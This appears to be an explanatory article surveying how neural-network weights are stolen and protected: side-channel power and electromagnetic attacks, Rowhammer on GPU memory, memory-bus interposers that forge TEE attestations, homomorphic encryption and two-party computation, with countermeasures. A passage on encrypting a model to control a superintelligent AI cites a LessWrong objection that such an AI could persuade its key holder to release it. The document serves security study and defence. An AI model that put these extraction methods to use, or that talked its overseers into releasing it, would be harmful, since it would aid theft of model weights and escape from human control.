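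A microcontroller performs one multiplication at a time, but accelerators perform many at once, so a measurement of the whole chip's power combines the power used by all of them. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (Brosch, Probst and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on a reconfigurable chip by varying the number of multipliers, which all received the same input but had their own weights. With one multiplier, about 20,000 traces were enough to identify the weight. With eight or more, wrong guesses scored higher than all the correct ones, even with 100,000 traces.

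The attack stopped working at about 15 multipliers even in a noise-free simulation, so averaging more traces to remove random noise can't solve the whole problem. When multipliers receive the same input, their power use rises and falls together, and a wrong weight can match the total better than any of the real weights does.

Attackers can get around this by holding a small electromagnetic probe over one part of the chip. BarraCUDA, which Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues published in 2025, used such a probe on Nvidia's Jetson Nano, a small GPU computer for robots and cameras. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, the attack recorded about 15 million traces over ten days. The network had random weights rather than trained ones. When searching for each new weight, the attack used the true values of the earlier weights, so early mistakes could not affect later results.

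In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of traces needed by modelling the GPU more accurately. GPUs run threads in groups, and on their target, the newer Jetson Orin Nano, each group multiplied the same weight by 16 different inputs at the same moment. They predicted the total number of bit flips across all 16 results, rather than predicting those in one result and treating the other 15 as noise. They recovered all 288 weights in the first of the network's two convolutional layers, which used 8-bit weights. *Kraken* gives both 300,000 and 100,000 as the average number of traces, compared with millions for BarraCUDA. By combining readings from three moments at which the chip used the same weight, they recovered one weight with just over 10,000 traces.

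Horvath and colleagues attacked only the first layer, and their method depends on the attacker controlling that layer's inputs. Each result in the GPU's registers combined four unknown weights, so they set three of every four inputs to zero to isolate one weight. An attacker can't set the second layer's inputs this way, because those inputs are the first layer's activations. A language model's users can't set even the first layer's inputs this way, because they can choose tokens but not the lists of numbers that represent them.

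Horvath and colleagues also used an antenna to measure emissions from an Nvidia RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card, while it ran the language model Llama 3.2 1B. They could tell from the emissions how many tokens the model generated. To test whether the emissions also leaked weights, they assumed they already knew seven of the eight weights that contributed to a result and looked for the eighth among 5,106 candidates. They recorded 2 million traces from 100 cm away, through a sheet of glass. The correct value ranked first for one matrix, fifth for another and twelfth for a third. They say exploiting this leak isn't yet practical.

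The target could be smaller than the full model. Many developers adapt a public model using LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a relatively small number of additional ones. An attacker who already has the public model would need to steal only the added weights. Horvath and colleagues suggest this as a use for their attack but didn't try it.

### Why deep networks are harder to extract than ciphers

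All these attacks recovered only small networks or the first layers of larger ones. To test whether better equipment would be enough to go further, Qaiss and colleagues simulated an attacker who sees the exact number of bits that flip at every step, without noise, but has to work through a trained network using their own recovered weights.

| Target | Layers | Weights | Noise-free traces needed |
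| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AES, a standard cipher | 1 | 16 key bytes | under 10 |
| Small image network | 8 | 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | more than 200,000 |

The AES traces give the exact key, whereas the figures for the networks are for recovering a surrogate that matches the original's accuracy. Exact recovery of the eight-layer network failed even with 150,000 traces. The attack on ResNet-18 failed after more than $5,000 of computing. ResNet-18 has only slightly more weights than VGG-11, so depth seems to matter more than size.

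Qaiss and colleagues say the number of traces needed grows exponentially with depth. In VGG-11, the second layer took 500 traces, the third 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000. But 20,000 were enough for a good copy of the whole network, whereas the eleventh layer alone would have taken about 320,000 if the number had kept doubling. Three networks are too few to establish the exact rate of growth, though they show that CSI-NN's linear estimate leaves out many of the traces needed.

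One cause is rounding, which makes neighbouring 16-bit weights give the same result on some inputs. When only the product is rounded, a weight and its nearest neighbour give the same result for about a quarter of inputs. This rises to about half for the second weight in a sum, and to nearly all for weights late in a long sum. Ciphers don't have this problem because they scramble data so thoroughly that similar keys give very different intermediate results.

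The other cause is that activations vary less in deeper layers. A classifier has to give thousands of different cat pictures the same answer, so it discards information along the way. Some activations in those layers take only a few values, and others are almost always zero. The attack can't find a weight whose input is always zero, because the product of weight and input is zero for every guess of the weight.

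Attackers can limit this problem by choosing better inputs. Qaiss and colleagues found that photographs gave fewer errors than random numbers in nearly every layer. A convolutional layer applies its kernel at many positions in each picture, so the attacker can measure each weight at the position where that weight's input varies most. With 40,000 traces, the attack on VGG-11 failed when the attacker used one fixed position but succeeded when the attacker chose a position for each weight.

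Random weights are a poor substitute for trained ones in such tests. When Qaiss and colleagues gave the eight-layer network random weights between −5 and 5, as in BarraCUDA, the activations exceeded the range of the 16-bit format from the fourth layer on. Extraction then failed completely in the deeper layers.

### Why a surrogate needs fewer traces

The rounding that hides the exact weights also makes it less necessary to recover them exactly. Qaiss and colleagues changed one weight by the smallest possible amount and found that, within a few additions, more than 80% of the running sums were the same as before. ReLU removes other errors, because a negative number that is slightly wrong still becomes zero. Many of the attacker's mistakes therefore disappear before they can affect the network's output. Errors in weights whose inputs are always zero don't matter either, at least for the kinds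 of input the attacker has tried.

A few mistakes seriously damage the copy, but the attacker can find them. In the eight-layer network, the final layer's inputs are never negative. Reversing the sign of every weight that feeds one output changes only the sign of each running sum, which hardly affects the number of bit flips. The attack sometimes picked the wrong signs, and the copy then consistently misclassified one class of pictures. A few labelled pictures were enough to reveal the fault, and reversing the signs again fixed it.

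Even a partial extraction can be useful to an attacker. They can tell where the extraction starts to fail because the best guess no longer stands out from the others. They can then keep the layers recovered up to that point and train the rest on their own data. In the simulations, the more layers the attacker had extracted, the fewer training pictures they needed to come within 1.1 percentage points of the original network's accuracy.

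### Adding realistic noise

Building a surrogate takes many more traces when the readings are noisy. With random errors of about four bit flips, the eight-layer network required about 200,000 traces instead of 5,000. With eight flips it required 400,000, and with sixteen, 800,000 were not enough.

Real measurements seem to be far noisier than that. Qaiss and colleagues simulated the BarraCUDA experiment and got a similar success rate with errors of about 850 flips. At that noise level, 12.24 million traces were enough to recover exactly only 33.9% of the first-layer weights in EfficientNet-B0, a trained image network, and 1.7% of the second-layer weights.

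Better methods could improve on these results. The simulation's noise estimate comes from *BarraCUDA*. *Kraken* needed far fewer traces on a similar device by adding up many results that share a weight, which the simulation didn't do. The weights in *Kraken* were also 8-bit integers. A chip can add integer products exactly if its register is large enough, so using integers would largely remove the rounding problem, but variation would still shrink in deep layers. Qaiss and colleagues left integer networks for later work, and they knew of no attack that had extracted every layer of a realistically deep trained network from a device.

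### Learning only which neurons fire

A side channel can also help an attacker recover weights indirectly, by revealing whether each ReLU neuron is on or off. In the earlier example, u + 3v − 1, the attacker holds v at zero and raises u until the neuron turns on at u = 1. With u at zero, the neuron turns on at v = 1/3. The pre-activation is zero at both points, so the weight on u is −1 times the bias and the weight on v is −3 times the bias. Both weights are positive because the neuron turns on as the inputs increase. The attacker therefore knows the weights (1, 3) and the bias −1 up to a positive scale, which is enough for an equivalent ReLU network.

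Attackers who see only outputs use the same critical points, but they also have to work out which neuron caused each bend and on which side of the bend that neuron is active. Reading the neuron's state reveals both directly.

Hua and colleagues studied an accelerator that saved time by not writing zeros to memory. The missing writes showed which activations were zero, even when the chip encrypted the data. By searching for the inputs at which activations stopped being zero, the researchers found the ratio of each weight to its bias. Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2026) used electromagnetic readings of individual ReLU states to extend label-only extraction to networks that aren't fully connected.

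A neuron's on/off state should be easier to read from a noisy trace than the last bits of a weight. But the attacker still has to choose inputs precisely and find each neuron's computation in the trace. The attacker also can't recover some weights in deeper layers, as in attacks on outputs.

### Countermeasures and their costs

An owner can protect the architecture by making different computations look alike. Activation functions can run for a fixed time whatever the input, though Batina and colleagues warn that this slows them down. A server can give each customer a separate part of the cache, which leaves each customer less space, or keep changing where the cache stores data. A program can also make decoy memory accesses, but these take time and energy.

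Hiding layer sizes completely adds a lot of computation because every layer has to perform as many multiplications as the largest. In the digit-recognition network with layer widths 784-512-64-10, the three layers perform 401,408, 32,768 and 640 multiplications. Padding each layer to 401,408 raises the total from about 435,000 to 1.2 million, a factor of 2.8. An observer could still count the layers unless the owner added dummy ones.

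A chip can protect its weights by computing the neurons within each layer in a new random order on every run, though the layers themselves must still run in sequence. If a layer has 50 neurons, a given neuron is in the expected place in only about one trace out of 50, so the correlation falls about 50-fold. The number of traces needed grows with the square of that factor, or about 2,500 times. An attack that took 1,000 traces on a microcontroller would then take 2.5 million. Shuffling requires a source of random numbers but changes the arithmetic very little, and it doesn't protect a layer whose neurons are all computed at the same time.

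Masking gives stronger protection by splitting each secret number into random parts. To mask an 8-bit weight of 3, the chip might draw the random number 200 and replace the weight with 200 and 59, which add up to 259, or 3 after wrapping around at 256. It multiplies the input by each part, keeps the two running sums separate, and draws a new random number for the next run. Either part alone is equally likely to be any of the 256 possible values, so its bit flips reveal nothing about the weight.

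The chip has to do at least twice as many multiplications and needs a large supply of random numbers. ReLU is even harder because the chip must determine whether the total is positive without adding the parts together. To defeat masking, an attacker has to combine readings from both parts, which is called a higher-order attack and usually requires many more traces. Brosch and colleagues knew of no such attack on a masked neural network. *Kraken* also uses the term "higher-order", but it combined readings to reduce the number of traces needed, and its target had no masking.

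The owner can also weaken the signal itself by adding circuits that generate noise, which use extra power, or by enclosing the device in metal. Horvath and colleagues say metal shielding would stop the leak they picked up with an antenna, but it wouldn't stop a customer who can open the case.

A fast accelerator has some protection because it performs many operations at once. Brosch and colleagues consider masking unnecessary for chips that multiply one input by more than about 15 weights at a time, if the attacker can measure only the chip's total power. This parallelism wouldn't protect the Jetson Orin Nano. Its silicon has no metal cover, so anyone who buys one can place a probe directly over the part of the GPU that does the multiplying.

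## Encrypting the model in storage and in memory

Ordinary encryption protects a model only while nobody is running it, because the program that runs the model must first get the key and decrypt the file.

Suppose a company has a private model the size of Llama 3 8B and runs it on a rented server. At two bytes per weight, the file is about 16 gigabytes. The company encrypts the file and keeps the key on a separate key server. When the service starts, it fetches the key, decrypts the file in the rented server's main memory and copies the weights to the GPU over PCIe, the connection between the main processor and the GPU. The weights then stay in GPU memory until the service stops.

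| Where the weights are | Form | Who could copy them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disk | encrypted | only someone who also gets the key |
| Main memory, while loading | plain | an administrator, or an intruder with the same rights |
| PCIe | plain | someone who attaches a recording device |
| GPU memory | plain | an administrator, or a program that breaks the GPU's isolation |

Encrypting the model file protects the weights from someone who steals the disk or a backup, but not from an administrator of the running server, who can copy the weights from memory or intercept the key when it arrives. A model on a phone is even harder to protect, because an app that works offline has to contain the key or some way of computing it, and the attacker may own the phone.

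### Encrypted models in mobile apps

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 46,753 popular Android apps from American and Chinese stores. Of the 1,468 apps that ran machine-learning models on the phone, 602 (41%) left their models unencrypted. The researchers identified encrypted files by how random their bytes looked. Encrypted models had close to the maximum entropy of 8 bits per byte, while unencrypted ones typically had between 3.5 and 7.5.

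To steal an encrypted model, Sun and colleagues ran the app and searched its memory for the decrypted copy. The paper's abstract reports success on 66% of the apps with protected models. According to the introduction, they extracted 18 different models, which affected 347 apps, or 43% of those with protected models. A few developers had encrypted their files several times or encrypted the app's code as well, but the decrypted model still appeared in memory. The researchers deliberately used simple tools, so a more skilled attacker would probably have done better.

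There seems to be no newer count on this scale. In a small trial, *THEMIS* (2025) found that an existing method of extracting models from memory failed on nearly half of the encrypted models. *NeuroDeX* (2025) cites an 82.73% success rate in running models for DeMistify, a tool that extracts models from apps and reuses the code around them. These figures measure different things, so they don't show whether protection has improved since 2020.

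### Copying weights from a running server

*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes Hermes, a 2021 attack that used a device on the PCIe connection to record data on its way to the GPU. The recorded packets included memory addresses. Software usually loads a network's layers in order and gives each an unbroken stretch of memory, so the attacker could use the addresses to work out where each layer began and ended. Hermes reconstructed networks with no loss of accuracy.

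Other attacks use a weakness of memory chips called Rowhammer. These chips store each bit as an electric charge, and rapidly and repeatedly reading one row of bits can make charge leak from the next row until a bit flips. The 2022 attack DeepSteal used this effect to learn some bits of a network's weights, then trained a surrogate that matched those bits.

In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used Rowhammer to gain access to all of a GPU's memory. Each program on a GPU has its own page table, which translates the program's addresses into physical memory locations. A program can reach only the locations in its table, so an attacker who can edit the table can read any part of the GPU's memory.

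The attacker steers one of their own page tables into a row that contains a bit known to flip easily. They hammer the neighbouring rows until that bit flips, which makes an entry in the table point to a different location. They repeat this until the entry points to a page of data they control. Then they free that page and steer a second page table into its place. The attacker's program can now edit the second table as if it were ordinary data.

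Lin and colleagues used this access to take cryptographic keys and the weights of a language model from other programs' memory. They needed only the ability to run an ordinary program on the same GPU, an Nvidia RTX A6000. They assumed that the GPU's error correction was off. Turning it on can slow the GPU by up to 10% and uses about 6% of its memory. The researchers found two cloud providers that left it off by default. Most large data-centre GPUs use a different type of memory, HBM, and the researchers knew of no successful Rowhammer attack on it.

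### Scattering the weights in GPU memory

CloakLM is designed to make stolen memory contents useless rather than to prevent the theft. It loads the layers in random order, scatters each layer's two-megabyte pages around GPU memory, and fills idle PCIe capacity with dummy traffic. The page tables record where each page is, so the model runs as usual. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of address ranges stored in adjacent pages fell from 91% to 2%.

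Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM against an attacker who already knew the architecture and one correct answer. Without CloakLM, they rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes of a model from a memory dump in about eight hours by trying different orders for the pieces until the model gave the correct answer. With CloakLM, they couldn't rebuild even 64 megabytes in that time. They also simulated Hermes on a small two-class classifier, and CloakLM reduced the stolen copy's accuracy from about 90% to about 50%, no better than guessing. The dummy traffic increased the time to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to over eight minutes. CloakLM added about nine seconds to the 8-billion-parameter model's loading time and had no measurable effect on its speed afterwards.

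Sixty-four megabytes fills 32 pages, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10^35 ways. An attacker might not have to search through so many orders if the owner adapted the model from a public one. The attacker could instead compare each stolen page with the public weights and look for the closest match. In Llama 3 8B, a single page can hold 256 complete rows of an "up" matrix, which should be enough for a comparison. Neither attack in the tests used this method.

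The page tables are another weakness. Lin and colleagues point out that Nvidia GPUs keep them in GPU memory, so a complete memory dump should include the information needed to put the pages back in order. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that CloakLM fails against anyone who can read the page tables, and describe their goal as making the weights harder to recover, not keeping them secret.

### How protected hardware loads a model

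A trusted execution environment (TEE) keeps data encrypted in main memory even while a program is using it. A circuit in the processor encrypts data going to memory and decrypts data coming back, using a key that the operating system never receives. An administrator who copies the memory gets only encrypted data. Intel's SGX protects a single program. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a software-defined computer with its own operating system. This is more convenient, but the model's owner then has to trust everything in that operating system.

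Nvidia extended this protection to GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The company has published few details, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out much of the design by intercepting messages between Nvidia's software and the chip. A model owner can use the system as follows:

1. The server starts a protected virtual machine, and the processor records a fingerprint of the software it loads.
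2. The GPU checks Nvidia's digital signatures on its own internal software and reserves a protected region of its memory.
3. The Nvidia driver in the virtual machine and the GPU agree on a shared secret, from which they derive keys to encrypt the data that passes between them.
4. The processor signs a statement containing the software's fingerprint. The GPU signs a report with a key derived from an identity that Nvidia burned into the chip. These signed statements are called attestations.
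5. The owner's key server checks that both signatures are genuine and that the fingerprint matches software the owner has approved. If so, it sends the model's decryption key to the virtual machine over an encrypted connection.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the model in its protected memory, encrypts it again for the GPU and sends it over PCIe. The GPU decrypts it and stores the weights in the protected region.

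A cloud provider's staff can still shut the server down, but they should see only encrypted data in main memory and on PCIe. The approved software can still read the weights, so a bug in it could leak them. Encrypting memory also doesn't stop the power and electromagnetic attacks described earlier.

The H100 keeps the weights unencrypted in GPU memory, according to Gu and colleagues. The GPU blocks unauthorised programs from reading them, but someone who connected a probe to the memory could read them. Connecting a probe is difficult because the memory is in the same package as the processor, and opening the package could destroy the chip. Nvidia's security claims don't cover such attacks.

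Sources conflict on whether Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100, encrypts GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, say that weights stay encrypted in GPU memory, but their list of what the system encrypts includes only PCIe transfers, commands to the GPU and traffic between GPUs. Jain and colleagues say that both generations control access to the memory without encrypting it, but they cite a study of the H100. Neither paper tested this on Blackwell.

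### What the protection costs

Protected hardware usually slows a language model by less than 10%, though badly configured software can make the slowdown much larger. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) measures the slowdown on the H100 and on Intel processors without a GPU. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, measured it on Blackwell's B200 by running the same work on the same machine with protection on and off.

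| Hardware and task | Throughput lost | Measured by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intel processors, running a language model | under 10% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| H100, running a language model | 4–8% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| B200, running a language model with tuned software | 1–3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B200, running a language model with standard software | 30–40% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s, training | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |

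With protection on, the GPU still does arithmetic at almost full speed, and nearly all of the slowdown comes from communication. On the B200, protection added about 12 microseconds to each command from the main processor. In a synthetic test that needed about 181 commands for each step of text generation, it increased the time per step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When the software recorded all the commands once and sent them as a single unit, the time rose only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds.

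Encrypting traffic between GPUs causes a second slowdown, which tuning can't remove entirely. This slowdown is why training on eight GPUs lost more speed than running a finished model. Jain and colleagues say the protection covers GPUs joined by Nvidia's own links, at most a single rack of them, but not the ordinary network connections between racks.

### Attacks on the memory bus

In 2025, researchers published three attacks that defeat server TEEs with cheap hardware. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket.

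| Attack | Memory type | Cost of equipment | What the attackers obtained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WireTap | DDR4 | under $1,000 | an SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | under €50 | the ability to read and change memory protected by SGX |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | under $1,000 | Intel keys that can forge SGX and TDX attestations, and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |

All three work because these processors encrypt memory deterministically. As *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains, the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted data until the encryption key changes. An eavesdropper can therefore recognise repeated values without decrypting them.

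Suppose a program signs a message using a secret one-time number, which it processes two bits at a time. For each pair of bits, it copies one of four table entries to a fixed address. The attacker first learns how each entry looks when encrypted at that address: 7C for entry 0, 1F for entry 1, E4 for entry 2 and 9A for entry 3. If the memory traffic then shows E4, 1F, E4, the program used entries 2, 1 and 2, so the secret number is 10 01 10 in binary, or 38 in decimal. In the type of signature that Intel's attestation uses, anyone who learns this number can calculate the permanent signing key from the signature.

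In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extracted Intel's attestation key in this way from a single signing operation. They built the interposer with tweezers and a soldering iron and recorded the traffic with an outdated, second-hand logic analyser. Earlier researchers had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The attackers also needed control of the server's operating system to place the relevant data on the one memory channel they were recording and to pause the protected program at the right moments.

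Battering RAM's interposer behaves normally while the computer starts, then redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025). Intel and AMD had already issued fixes for an earlier attack by the same team, but these didn't stop Battering RAM, according to KU Leuven, whose researchers worked on both attacks.

The simple version of the eavesdropping attack is poorly suited to recovering weights. The processor encrypts memory in 16-byte blocks, each large enough for eight 16-bit weights, so there are far too many possible blocks for the attacker to learn how each one looks when encrypted. But a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that used patterns in encrypted traffic to extract model weights.

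### What the manufacturers promise

Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by saying that its memory encryption is not meant to prevent physical attacks of this kind. It says an optional integrity mode on its newer server processors can help against attacks that redirect addresses, such as Battering RAM. Intel took the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025), its announcement about the later attack of that name. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD also said that physical attacks were out of scope and that it planned no fix for TEE.fail. But in December 2025 AMD began releasing updates against a different physical attack that it also considered out of scope.

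Software updates can't fix the encryption on existing Intel processors, according to Chuang and colleagues. An earlier version of SGX, for personal computers, varied the encryption each time the processor wrote to memory, but it could protect only up to 512 megabytes. Intel dropped this method for servers so that SGX could protect up to a terabyte. A model the size of Llama 3 8B would have been too large for the earlier version's protected memory.

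Fabricked, a 2026 attack described by Tom's Hardware, does not require an interposer. A malicious cloud provider exploits the way AMD processors set up memory routing when they start. The attack gave the researchers full access to the memory of virtual machines protected by SEV-SNP and let them forge attestations, with a success rate of 100%. It needs neither physical access to the server nor code inside the virtual machine, so the manufacturers' exception for physical attacks does not cover it.

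### Why forged attestation is worse than a memory leak

A four-kilobyte page of memory holds 2,048 16-bit weights. Llama 3 8B would fill about 4 million such pages, so an attacker who obtained one page would have almost none of the model.

An attacker who can forge attestations can get a model's exact weights, without approximation or training. Suppose they have stolen an Intel attestation key and have a copy of the encrypted model file. On an ordinary computer, they write a false statement that a protected virtual machine is running the owner's approved software, and sign it with the stolen key. The signature is valid, so the key server sends the decryption key, and the attacker decrypts the file.

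An attacker can extract the attestation key from their own computer and use it to deceive any model owner who trusts Intel's signature, without tampering with the machine that runs the model. The fraud can continue until someone discovers that the key has leaked.

Requiring an attestation from the GPU as well may not help. Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from one computer as belonging to another, and passed the checks of two applications while running the work on an unprotected GPU. The applications relied on a forged Intel attestation for the computer's main processor, so the researchers controlled the software that was supposed to be protected.

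Owners can reduce this risk by accepting only processors that they know to be in a secure building. Chuang and colleagues report that several services have begun checking the location of their hardware or keeping lists of approved processors. *TEE Anchor* similarly proposes that organisations vouch for their own machines. With a list of approved processors, a key stolen from any other processor would be useless. But the owner must then trust the data centre to keep people with interposers away from its servers, and one reason to use a TEE was to avoid that trust. If the model runs on a customer's own server, the list offers little protection, because the customer controls both the approved processor and the building.

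## Computing on weights that stay encrypted

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In principle, an owner could encrypt a model's weights and send them to an untrusted server, which could run the model without the weights being readable even inside the processor. Running a model this way is thousands of times slower than ordinary computing. The output is also encrypted, so whoever holds the key has to decrypt it every time the model is used.

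### One neuron

A toy scheme shows how the arithmetic works. The owner chooses a secret key, here 10,007. To encrypt a whole number m, they take a random multiple of the key, add 100 × m, and add a small random error called noise. Encrypting the second neuron of the two-neuron network, u + 3v − 1, might give these numbers:

| Number | Multiple of the key | 100 × m | Noise | Encrypted number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
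| Weight on u: 1 | 52 × 10,007 | 100 | 2 | 520,466 |
| Weight on v: 3 | 37 × 10,007 | 300 | 3 | 370,562 |
| Bias: −1 | 81 × 10,007 | −100 | 1 | 810,468 |

A server that has only the encrypted numbers, or ciphertexts, can still run the neuron on the input (2, 5). It calculates 2 × 520,466 + 5 × 370,562 + 810,468 = 3,704,210. The owner decrypts this by dividing by the key and keeping the remainder, 1,620. Dividing by 100 gives 16.2, which rounds to 16, the correct pre-activation (2 + 15 − 1).

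The same arithmetic works with encrypted inputs and plain weights. A real key has to be far larger than 10,007. The 2026 systems described below use a scheme called CKKS, which handles fractions approximately and packs thousands of numbers into each ciphertext.

### Why depth is costly

Every operation increases the noise. The three ciphertexts began with noise of 2, 3 and 1, and the result had noise of 20. For the input (4, 15), the noise would reach 54, so the answer would round to 49 instead of 48.

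Multiplying two ciphertexts causes a bigger problem. The remainders for the weights 1 and 3 are 102 and 303, and their product, 30,906, is more than three times the key. Dividing by the key therefore leaves an unrelated remainder, and the answer is lost. A key of about a million would leave enough room, but each further multiplication by an encrypted number would need a key about 100 times larger.

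CKKS has a similar limit, set by a large public number called the modulus. Each multiplication uses up part of the modulus, so a ciphertext allows only a fixed number of multiplications in a row. After that, the server must refresh the ciphertext by bootstrapping, which means running the decryption calculation on it with an encrypted copy of the key. The result is a new encryption of the same number, with room for more multiplications.

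*Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) used a modulus of 1,763 bits, which allowed at most 13 multiplications in a row before the encrypted data had to be refreshed by bootstrapping. Bootstrapping itself used another 15. On an ordinary processor, one of the 32 blocks in Llama 3 8B took 478 seconds per generated token, including 360 seconds of bootstrapping.

Activation functions add to the depth. A server that can only add and multiply can calculate only polynomials, but ReLU requires a comparison, softmax requires exponentials and a division, and normalisation requires dividing by a square root. The server has to approximate each of them with a polynomial or a series of repeated multiplications.

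For example, the sigmoid of x is approximately 1/2 + x/4 − x³/48 + x⁵/480. At x = 1 this gives 0.7313, close to the true value of 0.7311. At x = 4 it gives 2.3, although a sigmoid never exceeds 1. The designer therefore has to know the range of every layer's inputs in advance.

Two earlier systems used approximations of this kind for the exponentials in softmax, but Yu and colleagues found that these failed on the wide range of values in Llama 3 8B. A more accurate softmax needed 43 multiplications in a row, up from 16 and 20 in the earlier systems. With the better approximations, the model predicted text from Wikipedia as well as the original did. The encrypted network computes a slightly different function from the original, but the difference need not make it less useful.

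### Who holds the key

In most systems for running encrypted networks, the user holds the key. The user encrypts a prompt, the server runs the model on the encrypted prompt using unencrypted weights, and the user decrypts the answer. This protects a patient's medical question, for example, from the company that runs the model, but it doesn't protect the weights from someone who breaks into the server.

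To protect the weights from the server, the owner has to encrypt them with a key that the server doesn't have, and the answers are encrypted with the same key. A user who has the key can decrypt the weights as well as the answers, so an owner who wants to hide the weights from users has to keep the key and decrypt every answer. Customers then can't use the model offline or without the owner's permission. The arrangement suits an owner who wants to rent an untrusted computer and read the answers themselves.

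An owner who decrypts answers for other people also has to check what they are decrypting. Someone running the toy neuron could send back 370,562, the encrypted weight on v, and claim it was an answer. The owner would decrypt it and return the weight, 3. In a public-key scheme, where anyone can encrypt, the attacker could disguise the number by adding a fresh encryption of zero. They could also submit hidden activations for decryption and solve for the weights by ordinary algebra. To prevent this, the owner would need proof that each ciphertext came from a complete run of the model, which would require more computation. Even then, users could train a copy on the decrypted answers.

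In a blog post, Andrew Trask proposed keeping the model encrypted (iamtrask, 2017). He trained small networks on unencrypted data while keeping their weights encrypted. One learned the logical function XOR, and another, with eight hidden neurons, classified film reviews as positive or negative. Trask argued that this would let people train valuable models on insecure computers without risking theft. He also saw it as a way to control a superintelligent AI, because a human with the key could decide whether to unlock the whole system or only individual predictions.

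If the encryption is secure, it protects the network against theft, because a thief could run the stolen network but couldn't read its answers. Trask warned that the simple scheme in his demonstration was possibly less secure than the alternatives. The key holder also has to take part in training, as well as approve the finished model's answers. The training error is encrypted, so they must decrypt it to find out whether the network is learning.

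The argument about control is weaker. An encrypted network receives the same inputs as the plain one and calculates the same activations, apart from small approximation errors. Encryption only prevents onlookers from reading them. This contradicts Trask's claim that, from an encrypted AI's perspective, the outside world would be encrypted too. In the discussion of *Building Safe A.I* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that a superintelligence could persuade the key holder to release it. Another thought the main danger was an AI pursuing the wrong goal, and that making its outputs unreadable wouldn't help with that. A third defended the proposal as a way to stop criminals from altering an AI, which is a more modest aim than controlling one. A later LessWrong post, *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*, set out to develop the idea further.

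### Splitting the calculation between two parties

In secure multiparty computation, several parties compute a result together without revealing their data to one another. Dahl (2017), in *Private Deep Learning with MPC*, answered Trask's post with a version for three parties, which works as long as they don't collude. Most systems for commercial models have two parties, a client with a private input and a server with private weights.

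The two parties split each activation into random shares that add up to the true value, as a masked chip does with its weights. For example, the client encrypts the input (2, 5) with its own key. The server applies the second neuron's plain weights to get an encryption of 16, adds a random number, here 200, and sends the result back. The client decrypts 216 and keeps it as its share, while the server keeps −200, and neither share alone reveals the 16.

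Adding shared numbers is easy because each party adds its own shares. To multiply two shared numbers x and y, the parties use random numbers a, b and c prepared in advance, where c = ab and each party has only a share of each. They reveal x − a and y − b, which look random, and use the formula

xy = c + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + (x − a)(y − b)

If x is 3, y is 5, a is 10 and b is 7, then c is 70 and the formula gives 70 − 49 − 20 + 14 = 15. Each party can calculate its share of the answer from its shares of a, b and c.

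ReLU needs a more elaborate exchange, such as a garbled circuit, which is an encrypted logic circuit that one party prepares and the other runs without seeing the values inside. A garbled circuit can calculate ReLU without a polynomial approximation, but the parties have to exchange messages at every layer.

Many recent systems use homomorphic encryption for the large matrix multiplications and shares for everything else. In one such system, *EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), the client decrypts masked intermediate results between stages, so the server never has to bootstrap. On BERT-Base, a language model with about 110 million weights, EncFormer was 1.9 to 3.5 times as fast as two systems that used only homomorphic encryption. The speedup depends on the client staying connected and doing part of the work.

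Some information gets out even when both parties follow the rules. The client learns the output, as intended, and both parties know the architecture. In *FESC* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a system for long documents, the public information also includes the size of each layer's data, the length of the input, the encryption settings and the order of operations. An owner who wants to keep the architecture secret would have to pad or disguise all of these.

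### A client that breaks the rules

Many two-party systems are proved secure only against semi-honest parties, who follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the messages they receive. In *MUSE*, Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues (2021) showed that a client who departs from the protocol can steal the server's weights.

The attack works because the client can change its share of any intermediate result. For the input (1, −1), the second neuron's pre-activation is −3, which ReLU should turn into zero. But if the client adds 100 to its share before the ReLU, the protocol calculates ReLU(97) = 97. The client then subtracts 100 from its new share, and −3 passes to the next layer as though there had been no ReLU. The client can also turn a neuron off by subtracting 100 before the ReLU.

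With this much control, the client can recover the weights of the two-neuron network one at a time:

1. It turns both neurons off and gets an output of 0, which is the output bias.
2. It keeps both neurons off but adds 1 to its share of the first neuron's activation. The output rises to 3, which is that neuron's outgoing weight.
3. It turns off only the second neuron and removes the first neuron's ReLU. The inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) now give outputs of 1.5, 7.5 and −1.5. Dividing by 3 gives pre-activations of 0.5, 2.5 and −0.5, so the bias is 0.5 and the weights are 2 and −1.
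4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for the other neuron.

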